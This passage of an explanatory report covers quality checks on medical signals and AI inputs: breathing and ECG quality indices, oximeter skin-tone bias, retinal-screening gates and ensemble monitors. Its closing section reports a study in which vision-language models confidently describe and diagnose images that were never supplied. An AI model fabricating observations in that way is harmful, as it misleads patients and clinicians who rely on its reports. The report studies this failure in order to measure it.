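A correlation of 1 means two shapes match perfectly, and the segment passes if *R* is above 0.75. Charlton and colleagues show one good segment, whose breaths lie almost on top of each other, with an *R* of 0.97, and one poor segment with an *R* of 0.54. Because every breath contributes to the template, even eight unrelated shapes would score about 1/√8, or 0.35, so a score of 0.54 is worse than it sounds.

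Charlton and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand using recordings from 34 heart-surgery patients, then tested them on 25 others. An expert had marked 792 of the test segments as good and 558 as poor. The index wrongly rejected 177 (22%) of the good segments and wrongly passed 99 of the poor ones. Breathing rates from the wrongly passed segments were less precise, with 95% of errors expected to fall within about 2 breaths a minute, compared with 0.7 for correctly passed segments. That is fairly reassuring, but the errors were measured against breaths marked by the same expert, who was not confident of finding every breath in the poor segments.

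Few indices get even this much testing. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of the field that concluded researchers had developed most of these algorithms ad hoc, without proper validation, and had rarely tried them in real time.

### Checking one sensor against another

All of the checks so far use a single signal. Software can also compare two estimates of the same quantity and accept them only when they agree. This works best when the two estimates are unlikely to fail together. Charlton and colleagues tested an older index that calculates the breathing rate twice from the same trace, so one disturbance can distort both results. The index gets one rate by counting breaths and the other from the dominant frequency, and it accepts the segment if the two differ by less than two breaths a minute. It passed only 60%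 of the good segments and let through 25% of the poor ones.

Comparing two sensors provides a stronger check. If an electrode comes loose, the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, may look as if the heart has stopped. But if a pressure sensor in an artery still registers a regular pulse, the heart is beating. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (Clifford, Long and colleagues, 2008) applied this comparison to 5,386 alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms, 43% of which were false. When an ECG alarm went off, the program examined 20 seconds of the blood pressure signal and canceled the alarm if that signal was clean and contradicted it. This removed 93.5% of the false alarms for a stopped heart and about 60% of false alarms overall, a real gain on wards where staff start ignoring alarms. The only true alarms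 it suppressed were for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that does not always disturb the blood pressure wave. The check is unavailable for the roughly one-third of intensive-care patients who have no sensor in an artery.

A longer stretch of signal also helps separate true alarms from false ones. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2015 competition to suppress false alarms, in which the winners' program removed 88% of the false alarms but also 8% of the true ones. With another 30 seconds of signal, it removed 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones. Whether it is safe to wait those 30 seconds depends on the alarm.

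Clifford and colleagues also describe a way to do without a pass mark. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noise, keeps a running estimate of the heart rate and shifts it toward each new reading. The noisier it assumes the reading to be, the smaller the shift. They multiply the assumed noise by

γ = e^(1/*s* − 1)

where *s* is the signal quality, from 0 to 1. At perfect quality γ is 1 and nothing changes. At *s* = 0.5 it is 2.7, and at *s* = 0.2 it is 55, so a reading of that quality barely moves the estimate.

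During a long stretch of poor signal, however, the estimate consists almost entirely of old readings. Many monitors more crudely repeat the last good value, like the oximeter with the frozen digits, where a blank display would at least show that the measurement had stopped. Repeating the value is reasonable for a few seconds because most patients don't change that fast, but Johnson and colleagues warn that over longer periods it can hide important events.

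### Accuracy and coverage

A strict quality index gives accurate readings, but only for a small part of the time. Charlton and colleagues ran their index on an hour of recordings from each of 100 intensive-care patients in Boston. It passed 34.9% of the segments that were not flat lines, and in a sample of the passed segments, the breathing rate was off by an average of 0.4 breaths a minute. Accepted rates typically came about a minute apart, and for 80% of the time the latest rate was less than five minutes old. That compares well with a ward where a nurse counts breaths every few hours. But coverage varied widely between patients. A quarter of them had a usable signal for about 12% of the time or less, and five had no usable segment in the hour.

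The designer sets the balance, which makes published accuracy figures hard to compare. *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care* (Grafton, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 premature babies for about a day each with a camera that measures distance and detects the chest rising and falling from outside the incubator, even in the dark or through a blanket. The study compared the camera's breath counts with those of the ordinary patient monitor and applied two quality checks to both signals. One required neighboring breaths to have similar heights, and the other required each breath to rise and fall in the expected way.

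Grafton and colleagues set the thresholds so that roughly 60% of the time would count as valid, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". Outside periods when someone was handling the baby, the camera signal was valid 57.8% of the time and the monitor signal 57.9%. When both were valid, they differed by an average of 1.44 breaths a minute. Looser thresholds increased both the valid time and the error. The 57.8% therefore reflects the choice of thresholds, and the study's result is the error at that percentage. Grafton and colleagues acknowledge "a natural conflict of interest", since they could choose when to compare the two methods, and they had found no earlier work that addressed the problem directly. They published the whole curve of error against valid time, which is probably the best remedy because readers can look up the error at the percentage of valid time they need.

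The curve is incomplete because Grafton and colleagues could measure the error only when both signals were valid, which was just 40.4% of the time. For another 17% of the time, the camera's reading passed its own checks, but there was no valid monitor reading to confirm it. The two methods often failed at different times, so at least one was valid 75.3% of the time. Adding a second sensor therefore raised coverage without loosening the limit, much as better blood tubes did in Madrid.

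An overall coverage figure also may not show when the gaps occur. When the babies breathed fewer than 25 times a minute, which is slow for a newborn, the camera's valid time dropped to 25.6% and its average error rose to 7.6 breaths a minute. These figures are uncertain because such periods were rare and the monitor is also unreliable at low rates. Between 25 and 35 breaths a minute, where there was more data, the camera was still valid only 31% of the time.

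The adult index has a similar weakness by design. If a patient stops breathing for 15 seconds in the middle of a segment, the software counts the pause as part of one very long breath. The breath durations then vary far more than the index allows, so the software rejects the segment. Charlton and colleagues rule out using their index to detect pauses in breathing or for patients who breathe irregularly. A check that defines a good signal as a regular one will tend to withhold readings just when the patient is in trouble. Coverage figures should therefore be broken down by the patient's condition, and a rejected segment should never silence a separate alarm for stopped breathing.

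### Recording why a segment failed

A segment is rejected whether the patient has stopped breathing or a cable has fallen out, but the two call for very different responses. Moulaeifard and colleagues keep some information about the cause by giving each kind of failure its own code. Their dataset contains about 6.4 million half-minute segments from 6,189 intensive-care patients. Every segment has a pulse signal, with breathing, ECG and blood pressure signals where available.

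| Code | What the check found |
|---|---|
| 1 | The signal passed every quality check |
| 0 | The signal was usable but failed at least one quality check |
| −2 | A flat line |
| −3 | Missing data |
| −11 | Breathing: no detectable peaks or troughs |
| −12 | Breathing: too few breaths |
| −13 | Breathing: too little material for template matching |
| −14 to −18 | Pulse and ECG: missing, too few or unusable beats, or too little material for template matching |
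| −19 | Blood pressure: no detectable start of a beat |

With codes like these, a hospital could send someone to check the cable after a −3 and the patient after a −12. The codes only record which step failed, so someone still has to find the cause. A −12 could mean a pause in breathing or a misplaced electrode.

The scheme gives the least detail about the segments where a warning would be most useful. A breathing signal with an *R* of 0.54 and one with irregular timing both get a 0, although the first suggests noise and the second may be a symptom. The dataset also leaves out any segment whose pulse signal has a negative code, so it can't be used to train a model on failed pulse signals or to estimate how often the pulse signal fails in practice.

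According to Johnson and colleagues, manufacturers of commercial monitors rarely share their signal quality indices, and those that do typically show only a traffic-light indicator.

### A limit for one signal and one algorithm

The signal quality required depends on what is being measured. Clifford and colleagues point out that noise above 20 hertz does not distort blood pressure estimates. In an ECG, the same noise can shift the detected peaks enough to spoil a measurement of beat-to-beat variation in heart rhythm, while the heart rate stays correct. Noise below 1 hertz disturbs only subtle features of an ECG but can cause large errors in blood pressure estimates.

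If the limit depends on the calculation, a better calculation might work on signals that a monitor rejects. *A novel spectral entropy-based index for assessing the depth of anaesthesia* (Ra, Li and Li, 2021) reports such a case. During surgery, many anesthetists use a monitor that turns electrical signals from the patient's brain into a number called the bispectral index (BIS), from 0 for almost no activity to 100 for fully awake. General anesthesia should keep it between 40 and 60. The monitor also rates the quality of the signal, and below a rating of 15 it displays no valid number. The stored data has −3276.8 in place of the missing number, which can badly distort an average. One such entry in a minute of readings of 50 brings the average down to about −5.

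Ra and colleagues built a different index from spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal's power spreads across frequencies. The index kept producing values while the BIS monitor was blank, and they conclude that their index is reliable even when the signal is poor.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from seven gaps in two patients, lasting 5 to 37 seconds. Each value of the new index averages 56 seconds of signal, so even at the end of the longest gap, about a third of the window came from outside the gap. For the shortest gap, more than nine-tenths did. Such an average would produce a smooth line across the gap whether or not the poor signal contained any information.

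Ra and colleagues also had no independent measure of how deeply the patients were asleep. They fitted the new index to BIS values, which were missing during the gaps, so they relied on the anesthetists' notes, which recorded no change in the patients' state. A monitor that repeated its last number would also have passed that test. The two indices matched worst in two other patients, and Ra and colleagues blame poor signal quality, which the new index is supposed to withstand. In *A novel empirical wavelet SODP and spectral entropy based index*, Schmierer, Li and Li (2022) tried a later index from the same university on four patients with poor signals, but that index was also trained on BIS values. A convincing test would compare the index with something outside the brain signal, such as whether the patient responds to a spoken command, or would add noise to a clean recording and check whether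 the index values stay stable.

Charlton and colleagues provide better evidence that a quality limit is reliable only with the algorithm it was tuned for. For each segment that their index passed, they compared two breathing rates, one from their own algorithm and one from the hospital monitor. In the London test patients, their algorithm was wrong by more than two breaths a minute in 1.4% of segments and the monitor in 15.1%. In Boston the figures were 7.7% and 29.8%. The comparison favors their algorithm, because the index uses the same breath detector and so selects segments on which that detector works well. But this also shows that the limit suits a particular algorithm, so a hospital that updates the algorithm should test the limit again.

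### A clean signal and a wrong reading

All of these checks test for noise, implausible values or disagreement, so they miss errors that cause none of these. Pulse oximeters can produce such an error. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. *Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications* (Park, Seok and colleagues, 2022) explains that hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light and hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation by comparing the two. A quality index for this signal checks whether the pulse is regular and well shaped, but the oxygen estimate can be too high even when the pulse is perfect.

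*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients. At the University of Michigan, when the oximeter showed a seemingly acceptable 92% to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients; in a second group, from several hospitals, the figures were 17% and 6% (as summarized by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). A 2024 review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, found some inaccuracy linked to ethnicity in 17 of 18 retrospective studies.

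Those studies used ethnicity as a stand-in for skin color. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin color directly, with a handheld instrument, in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five cheap oximeters that the National Health Service had given people with covid to use at home. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

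Even a gap that small matters near a cut-off. The home patients were told to seek help at a reading of 94% or lower. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. With no bias, about 25% of readings would be above 94% and falsely reassuring. If the device reads 1.5 points too high, that rises to about 43%. Martin and colleagues found differences on this scale between light and dark skin. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin were above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin. Martin's patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have worsened the bias, so the figures may be different for people at home.

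Checking one oximeter against another would not expose the problem, since all five devices erred in the same direction. A stricter quality limit would not expose it either, because the fault is in how the device turns light into a number. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes the fault to the combination of melanin, the pigment in skin, with light sources that emit a range of wavelengths instead of just one. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study of a prototype with lasers, found almost no difference between dark and light skin. If the result holds in larger trials, the remedy is a better sensor. A stricter limit might even do harm, because melanin also absorbs some of the light and could weaken the signal, so the display would go blank more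 often for people with darker skin.

The usual accuracy standard can also miss the bias. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, which combines random error and bias in one figure. In the example above, a bias of 1.5 points raises it only from 3.0 to √(3² + 1.5²), or about 3.4. Martin and colleagues note that the 2017 edition of the international standard for oximeters relied on this figure alone, required measurements from only ten people and did not specify their skin tones. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended testing on a range of skin tones since 2013, but Sleep Review reports a study in which only 25% of the clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color.

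The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is stricter. It calls for at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones and a limit on how much bias may vary between them. It was still a non-binding draft in April 2026. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on the market will meet the new criteria without major changes. Martin and colleagues doubt that the criteria are strict enough. In the saturation range they studied, a device would still count as performing equally well on light and dark skin if its readings differed by 1.5 points between the two, which is as large as the gap they measured in the worst of the five devices they tested.

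## Adding a separate input check to an AI model

Designers can build the same kind of gate for an AI model as a separate program. It has to be separate because a model may give a diagnosis even when the lesion isn't visible, as the masked skin photos showed.

Much of what we know about such gates in daily use comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so clinics photograph patients' retinas through the pupil, and software grades the photos. A blink, a small pupil or a bright room can spoil a photo.

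### Learning quality from human ratings

Systems that grade eye photos usually screen them with a classifier trained on photos that people labeled gradable or ungradable. The classifier estimates the probability *p* that a new photo is gradable, and the system compares *p* with a threshold *t*. *HierarchiRetina* (2026) describes one such system, which gives a photo a severity grade only if *p* is at least *t*. A photo with a *p* of 0.4 would get a grade if *t* were 0.3 but not if it were 0.5.

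The training labels in that project put "ungradable" at grade 5, just above the most advanced disease. The designers kept it off the severity scale because a model that used all the grades as a measure of severity would rank a blurred photo as worse than the most advanced disease. The quality check and the grader share a network, which saves computation, but a fault the network doesn't detect could get past both.

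A classifier of this kind can catch blur and bad lighting if its training photos contained plenty of both, but it can do badly on other faults. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested a commercial system at a health center in Punjab, India, where human graders called 50 of 686 eyes ungradable. The software rejected only four eyes, all among those 50. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataract, a clouding of the lens, and the software rejected none of these.

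The human ratings are themselves unsteady. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, had two experienced checkers judge the photos from ten Danish general practices. The checkers agreed on 89.2% of them, but since most photos are fine, two people would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

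where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here *p*ₑ comes to about 0.77 and κ was 0.53, which counts as moderate. Krogh and colleagues treated a photo as ungradable if either checker rejected it, which gave 68 photos, or 18.6%. The agreement rate implies that the checkers disagreed about roughly 40 of the 68. A classifier that had learned one checker's taste perfectly would still look mediocre to the other.

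(The same formula exposes a problem in the Punjab study. Duggal and colleagues report a κ of 0.69 between software and graders on image quality, but their counts give about 0.14.)

A photo that looks poor to a person may also be good enough for the model. The software in the Danish trial can return a gray result for insufficient quality, but it never did. Krogh and colleagues had a specialist diagnosis from a second visit for 62 of the photos that the checkers rejected, and the software had been right about 58 of them (94%, compared with 88% of the good photos). Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here, though, because 58 of the 62 eyes were healthy and a program that always reported "no disease" would have done equally well. The software found two of the four diseased eyes in the rejected photos, compared with 12 of 15 in the good ones. These numbers are too small to settle whether the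 rejected photos were usable.

Software can be more lenient or stricter than doctors in judging image quality. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran two commercial systems on the same patients in Germany. One of them, RetCAD, scores quality from 0 to 100 and marks a photo as unfit below 25. Photos that an ophthalmologist rated uninterpretable averaged 32, so many of them would have passed. The scoping review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a study in which the software classified 36% of images as ungradable, compared with 16% for the ophthalmologist.

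An AI model may not receive the same picture that a person rated for quality. In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) shrank every photo to 384 pixels on a side before grading it. At that size, a bleed ten pixels wide in a photo 4,096 pixels across would end up about one pixel wide. The original can look crisp to a rater but lose the detail that matters before it reaches the model. Conversely, a photo too dark for a person to read may contain differences in brightness that software can use.

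Whether the model still grades a photo correctly is a better target for the check than whether a person would accept the photo. Designers could find the limit much as the Istanbul laboratory did with blood, by taking good photos, blurring or darkening them in steps, and recording when the model's grades start to change. Like the limit for breathing signals, this one would apply only to the model they tested.

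Developers should also test whether the quality score affects the model's behavior. Sulman and colleagues built a grader that was supposed to use an image-quality score to steer each photo toward one of three specialized sub-networks. The score's correlation with the weight of the sub-network for severe disease was only −0.17 in one version and −0.02 in another. The steering varied with disease severity instead, and the researchers found no evidence that it varied with image quality.

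### Distance from the training data

A detector of out-of-scope inputs needs no quality ratings. It turns every training input into a list of numbers, or features, usually taken from an inner layer of a neural network, and measures how far a new input lies from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

Here *z* contains the features of the new input, *μ* contains the average features of the training inputs, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little.

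Suppose there are only two features, and they vary independently. Brightness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and redness averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2. One new photo has a brightness of 65 and a redness of 21, so it is 1.5 standard deviations off on the first and 0.5 on the second:

*d* = √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.6

Another has a brightness of 55 and a redness of 30:

*d* = √(0.5² + 5²) = 5.0

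In plain units, the second photo is closer to the average than a slightly brighter version of the first (11 away versus about 16), but its redness is far outside the usual range. If the features follow bell curves, a cut-off of 3 would reject about 1% of ordinary photos. That cut-off would accept the first photo and reject the second.

Such a detector should stop the dog photograph easily, and perhaps a picture from an unfamiliar camera, but it misses any difference that the features don't capture. For example, Poschkamp and colleagues included children, who may fall outside the manufacturers' approved population. A photo of a six-year-old's retina could closely resemble the training photos and still be out of scope.

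Sulman and colleagues trained a model to grade photos from two collections and tested it on a third. Its agreement with the human grades was 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.746 for a version also trained on the third collection. Adjusting the four cut-offs between grades, using 200 labeled photos from the third collection, recovered about a third of the loss. That part of the loss arose because the third collection's human graders set the cut-offs differently, which no check on the photos could have detected.

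A distance check can also reject photos it should accept. Advanced disease is rare in most screening data, so a photo of a badly damaged retina may lie far from the average and be mistaken for something other than a retina. If a designer sets the cut-off using only ordinary photos, the system could withhold answers from the sickest patients.

### Disagreement among several models

A third kind of check runs several models on the same input and compares their results. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a 2025 version for software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Five extra models analyze the same scan as the main model. If most of them agree with it, the doctor gets a signal of increased confidence, and if few do, a signal to look more closely. The method needs nothing from the main model except its output,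 so a hospital can add it to a commercial product whose workings are secret.

The Stanford group tested the monitor on more than 2,900 scans. In 4% of cases, the main model was wrong and the monitor didn't flag the error. On scans with bleeding, the monitor raised accuracy by up to 38% in relative terms, with a false alarm rate below 1%. On scans without bleeding, the benefit outweighed the extra reviewing at the bleeding rates typical of emergency departments, but not at the lower rates typical of inpatients and outpatients.

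A monitor catches fewer errors for each needless review when the condition is rare, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main model misses one bleed in ten and makes no other mistakes, while the monitor flags 80% of the misses and 2% of the correct answers. Among 1,000 emergency scans with 200 bleeds, the monitor catches 16 of the 20 misses, and doctors do about 20 needless reviews. Among 1,000 outpatient scans with 10 bleeds, doctors still do about 20 needless reviews, but the monitor catches fewer than one miss on average.

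Instead of a fixed rule about how many models must agree, a designer can train a small network to make the decision. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, presented such a gating network at the AAAI conference in 2026. They average the class probabilities from three or five models and compute two numbers from the average *p̄*:

confidence = max *p̄*ₖ

disagreement = −Σ *p̄*ₖ log *p̄*ₖ

where *k* runs over the possible diagnoses. The gating network learns from a separate set of images, each labeled only by whether the combined models got it right. For a new image it estimates the chance of an error, and the system withholds the answer if that is above a threshold. This is the better target described above, since human opinion of the image plays no part in it.

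The second number is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it doesn't really measure disagreement, because averaging discards the individual predictions. If three of five models give a bleed a probability of 100% and the other two give it 0%, the average is 60% and the entropy is 0.67. Both values are the same if all five models give it 60%. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy also adds no information to the confidence, because it can be calculated exactly from it.

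That makes some of the results hard to explain. On head scans for bleeding, Nguyen Hong and colleagues report that their gate cut the risk-coverage error, roughly the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.0334 to 0.0089. If the task was a yes-or-no classification, disagreement can't explain the improvement. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images, two of which the gate rejected, so the improvement could be due to chance.

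The paper's comparison of methods is more useful. On chest X-rays, a simple confidence threshold rejected 35 ambiguous images and no out-of-scope ones, while ODIN, an established detector of unfamiliar inputs, rejected 14 out-of-scope images and no ambiguous ones. The gating network rejected nine out-of-scope images and six ambiguous ones. The paper does not explain how it sorted the images, and the zero counts suggest that the sorting may have relied on the methods' own scores. Another established detector, the energy score, withheld the answer on 96% of the X-rays and on every image in one set of lung scans, which prevents nearly all mistakes but makes it impractical to use.

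Like the five oximeters that erred in the same direction, the models in any ensemble can agree on a wrong answer if they learned from similar data. They can also disagree about a good image because the case is hard, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the picture should be retaken.

### Silence before speech recognition

Speech recognition needs an input check because a system can transcribe speech from a recording that contains none. Many current systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, generate a transcript piece by piece, each time choosing text that fits both the sound and the words so far. When a recording contains only silence or background hum, the sound hardly constrains the choice, and the system may produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

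A voice activity detector runs before the model and passes on only the stretches that contain speech. It cuts the recording into frames of perhaps 10 to 30 milliseconds. The crudest kind measures the loudness of each frame and keeps those that exceed the background by some margin, such as 15 decibels, which is about 32 times the background's power. A slammed door easily exceeds that threshold, so better detectors use a small network that has learned to distinguish speech from other sounds.

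Whisper's built-in check skips a segment by default if the estimated probability of no speech is above 0.6, unless the model's average confidence in the words it produced is high enough. The check can therefore keep an invented sentence if the model produced it with high confidence. An external detector helps because its result doesn't depend on that confidence.

The detector's errors are harder to spot. If it drops a quiet "no" before "chest pain", the transcript still reads smoothly but means the opposite. People who speak softly are the most likely to lose words this way. Keeping some extra sound before and after each detected stretch of speech reduces these losses, and marking the removed stretches in the transcript lets a reader listen to them.

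### Google's gate in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known account of an input-quality gate in clinical use. It is set in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to 10 weeks. Google had a model that identified signs of retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within 10 minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

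The model's designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a quality threshold. According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections added delays, because each image had to reach a remote server before anyone knew whether it was good enough. One nurse said that her clinic had scanned only 10 patients in the first two hours.

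Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off. This frustrated the nurses, particularly when they saw no sign of disease in the image and thought the trip pointless. Some spent time retaking or editing the image.

The system also let nurses identify positive cases on the spot and refer those patients sooner. The researchers changed the rule that caused most of the trouble, under which a rejected image automatically led to a referral. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable images together with the patient's records. This moved the work of dealing with a rejected photo from the patient to a specialist, without requiring a change to the threshold.

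### Rejection rates since then

Rejection rates in later programs range from almost zero to well over a third. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports rates of 8% to 39% for a later study at several sites in Thailand, where poor lighting and weak connections were again among the difficulties.

| Where | Rejected by the software | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|
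| Thailand, 11 clinics | More than 20% of images | Not reported |
| Thailand, later study | 8% to 39% of images | Not reported |
| Germany, IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients | About 25% of patients with photos |
| Germany, RetCAD | 7% of patients, though it scored them anyway | About 25% of patients with photos |
| Denmark | No images | 18.6% of images |
| Punjab | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes |

The German rows are the most informative because both systems were tested on the same patients' photos. IDx-DR, in 2018 the first autonomous system of its kind to win FDA approval, gives no grade when it rejects a set of photos. It also requires two photos of each eye, which a person with one eye can't supply. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated that if everyone without a usable result were sent to an ophthalmologist, IDx-DR would send 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because their photos were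 missing, incomplete or rejected.

Most of the safety that seemed to come from IDx-DR's stricter refusal of poor photos was also available by lowering the score at which RetCAD refers a patient. Screening with IDx-DR would miss two patients with severe disease, against 13 with RetCAD at its original cut-off. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered that cut-off, RetCAD also missed only two, with 766 referrals compared with 900 for IDx-DR. They chose the new cut-off using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on others.

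A gate that simply discards bad photos will also tend to exclude the patients the program is meant to find. Sulman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the share of patients who needed referral rose as image quality fell, from 17.4% to 27.8% in one collection and from 28.6% to 81.9% in another. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that the chance of getting a usable photo is affected by age, small pupils, cataract and swelling of the central retina, which is a complication of diabetes.

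This complicates the lesson from Thailand. In the second collection, more than four in five patients with the worst photos needed a specialist, so automatic referral would have been sensible. In Denmark, only four of the 62 poor photos showed an eye with disease. A clinic has to know how many of its own patients with poor photos need a specialist before it decides what to do when a photo is rejected.

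A poor record can mislead even when a system adjusts its answer instead of withholding it. MGH CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) proposes scoring the quality of a patient's coded health record and multiplying the model's prediction by

1 + *α* × (*S* − *S*ᵣ) / *S*ᵣ

where *S* is the patient's quality score, *S*ᵣ a reference average and *α* a strength, set at 2.5 for dementia. If a patient's score is 20% below the reference, the factor is 0.5, and a predicted risk of 40% becomes 20%. The group reports large gains in accuracy, on synthetic records. But patients with thin records tend to be those with less access to specialists, and the formula treats their missing paperwork as a sign of health. A score 20% above the reference would turn a risk of 70% into 105%.

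### Running the gate

The operator needs to know about a bad photo while the patient is still in the chair, because many people never make a second trip. A quality check that runs on the camera doesn't have to wait for the internet, even if the grading does. In a randomized trial of young people with diabetes, cited in Retinal Physician, everyone offered an AI exam on the spot completed it, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and reached 28 of them by phone. Only nine had followed the advice, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest. Those people had been told they might have eye disease, and a person who hears only that the photo was poor has less reason to travel.

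Retaking the photo works when the cause of the failure was temporary. If one photo in five fails because of blinks, and each attempt is independent, a single retake reduces the failures to one in 25. The flash makes the pupil shrink, so the Danish staff had instructions to wait at least 20 seconds between photos. In Punjab, patients sat in a darkened room for two minutes or more so that their pupils would widen without drops. Eye drops widen pupils more reliably and very rarely trigger acute glaucoma, which occurred in two of 6,760 people in one study that the IDx-DR paper cites. Neither retakes nor wider pupils clear a cataract, so after a few failures the operator should stop and treat the obstruction as a finding, because a patient whose lens is too cloudy to photograph through needs an eye doctor in any case.

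Someone has to record the cause so that these situations can be told apart later. In England, guidance that the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme updated in March 2026 requires screeners to record every failure to capture an image and whether the reason was technical, medical or physical.

Managers should then track the rejection rate for each site, camera and operator, since an overall average can hide a high rate at one clinic. MDedge reports a US study in which 42.5% of photos from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photos in primary care. Training might remove this difference, which looser thresholds would have hidden.

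Some variation in rejection rates is due to chance. A clinic that takes 200 photos a week and usually has 20% rejected will have between 14% and 26% rejected in most weeks. A jump to 35% is a good reason to visit the clinic, and so is a fall to zero. The Danish software passed every photo it received, and a manager who watched only for high rates would have mistaken that for a sign of excellent photography.

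A falling rate can also mean that staff have found a way around the gate. The Thai nurses who edited rejected images were trying to help their patients, but brightening a dark photo may make it pass the check without restoring any detail. The system should keep the rejected original and log each attempt so a reviewer can compare the version that passed with the one that failed.

Finally, the program needs to check a sample of its decisions against expert judgment. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, did this for Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, the system had caught 97.0% of the severe cases. They recommend such monitoring for all automated systems. For a gate, the sample should include patients whose photos the software rejected, and each of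 them should get a proper eye examination, because an expert may not learn any more from the same bad photo.

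## Whether AI models notice a bad input themselves

AI models can't be relied on to recognize a bad input and decline to answer, so systems need a separate check. When an image is missing, some models decline, but many others describe an image that isn't there. A small change in the prompt can switch a model from one behavior to the other.

### Missing images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues introduced Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that they never supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and license plates. The models received the questions with no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

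All the models were vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models in late 2025, and their mirage rates averaged over 60%. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

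Developers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, the same instruction raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%, perhaps because it implies that an image exists.

Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat apps than when they sent questions to the models through a programming interface, so the apps probably have some safeguard. But adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought the rates in the apps back up. Software can add a line like this automatically when a user attaches a file. If the upload then fails, the model receives the line but no image.

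The invented findings also leaned toward serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and cancers. The researchers tested only one model with one prompt, in which they told it that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis". Models can also make the opposite error. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported that a nonexistent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality, which could lead a sick person not to seek care.

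### Accuracy does not show that a model used the image

A model that ignored its images would seem bound to do badly on tests of image reading. To check, Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six such benchmarks with and without the images, and computed

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

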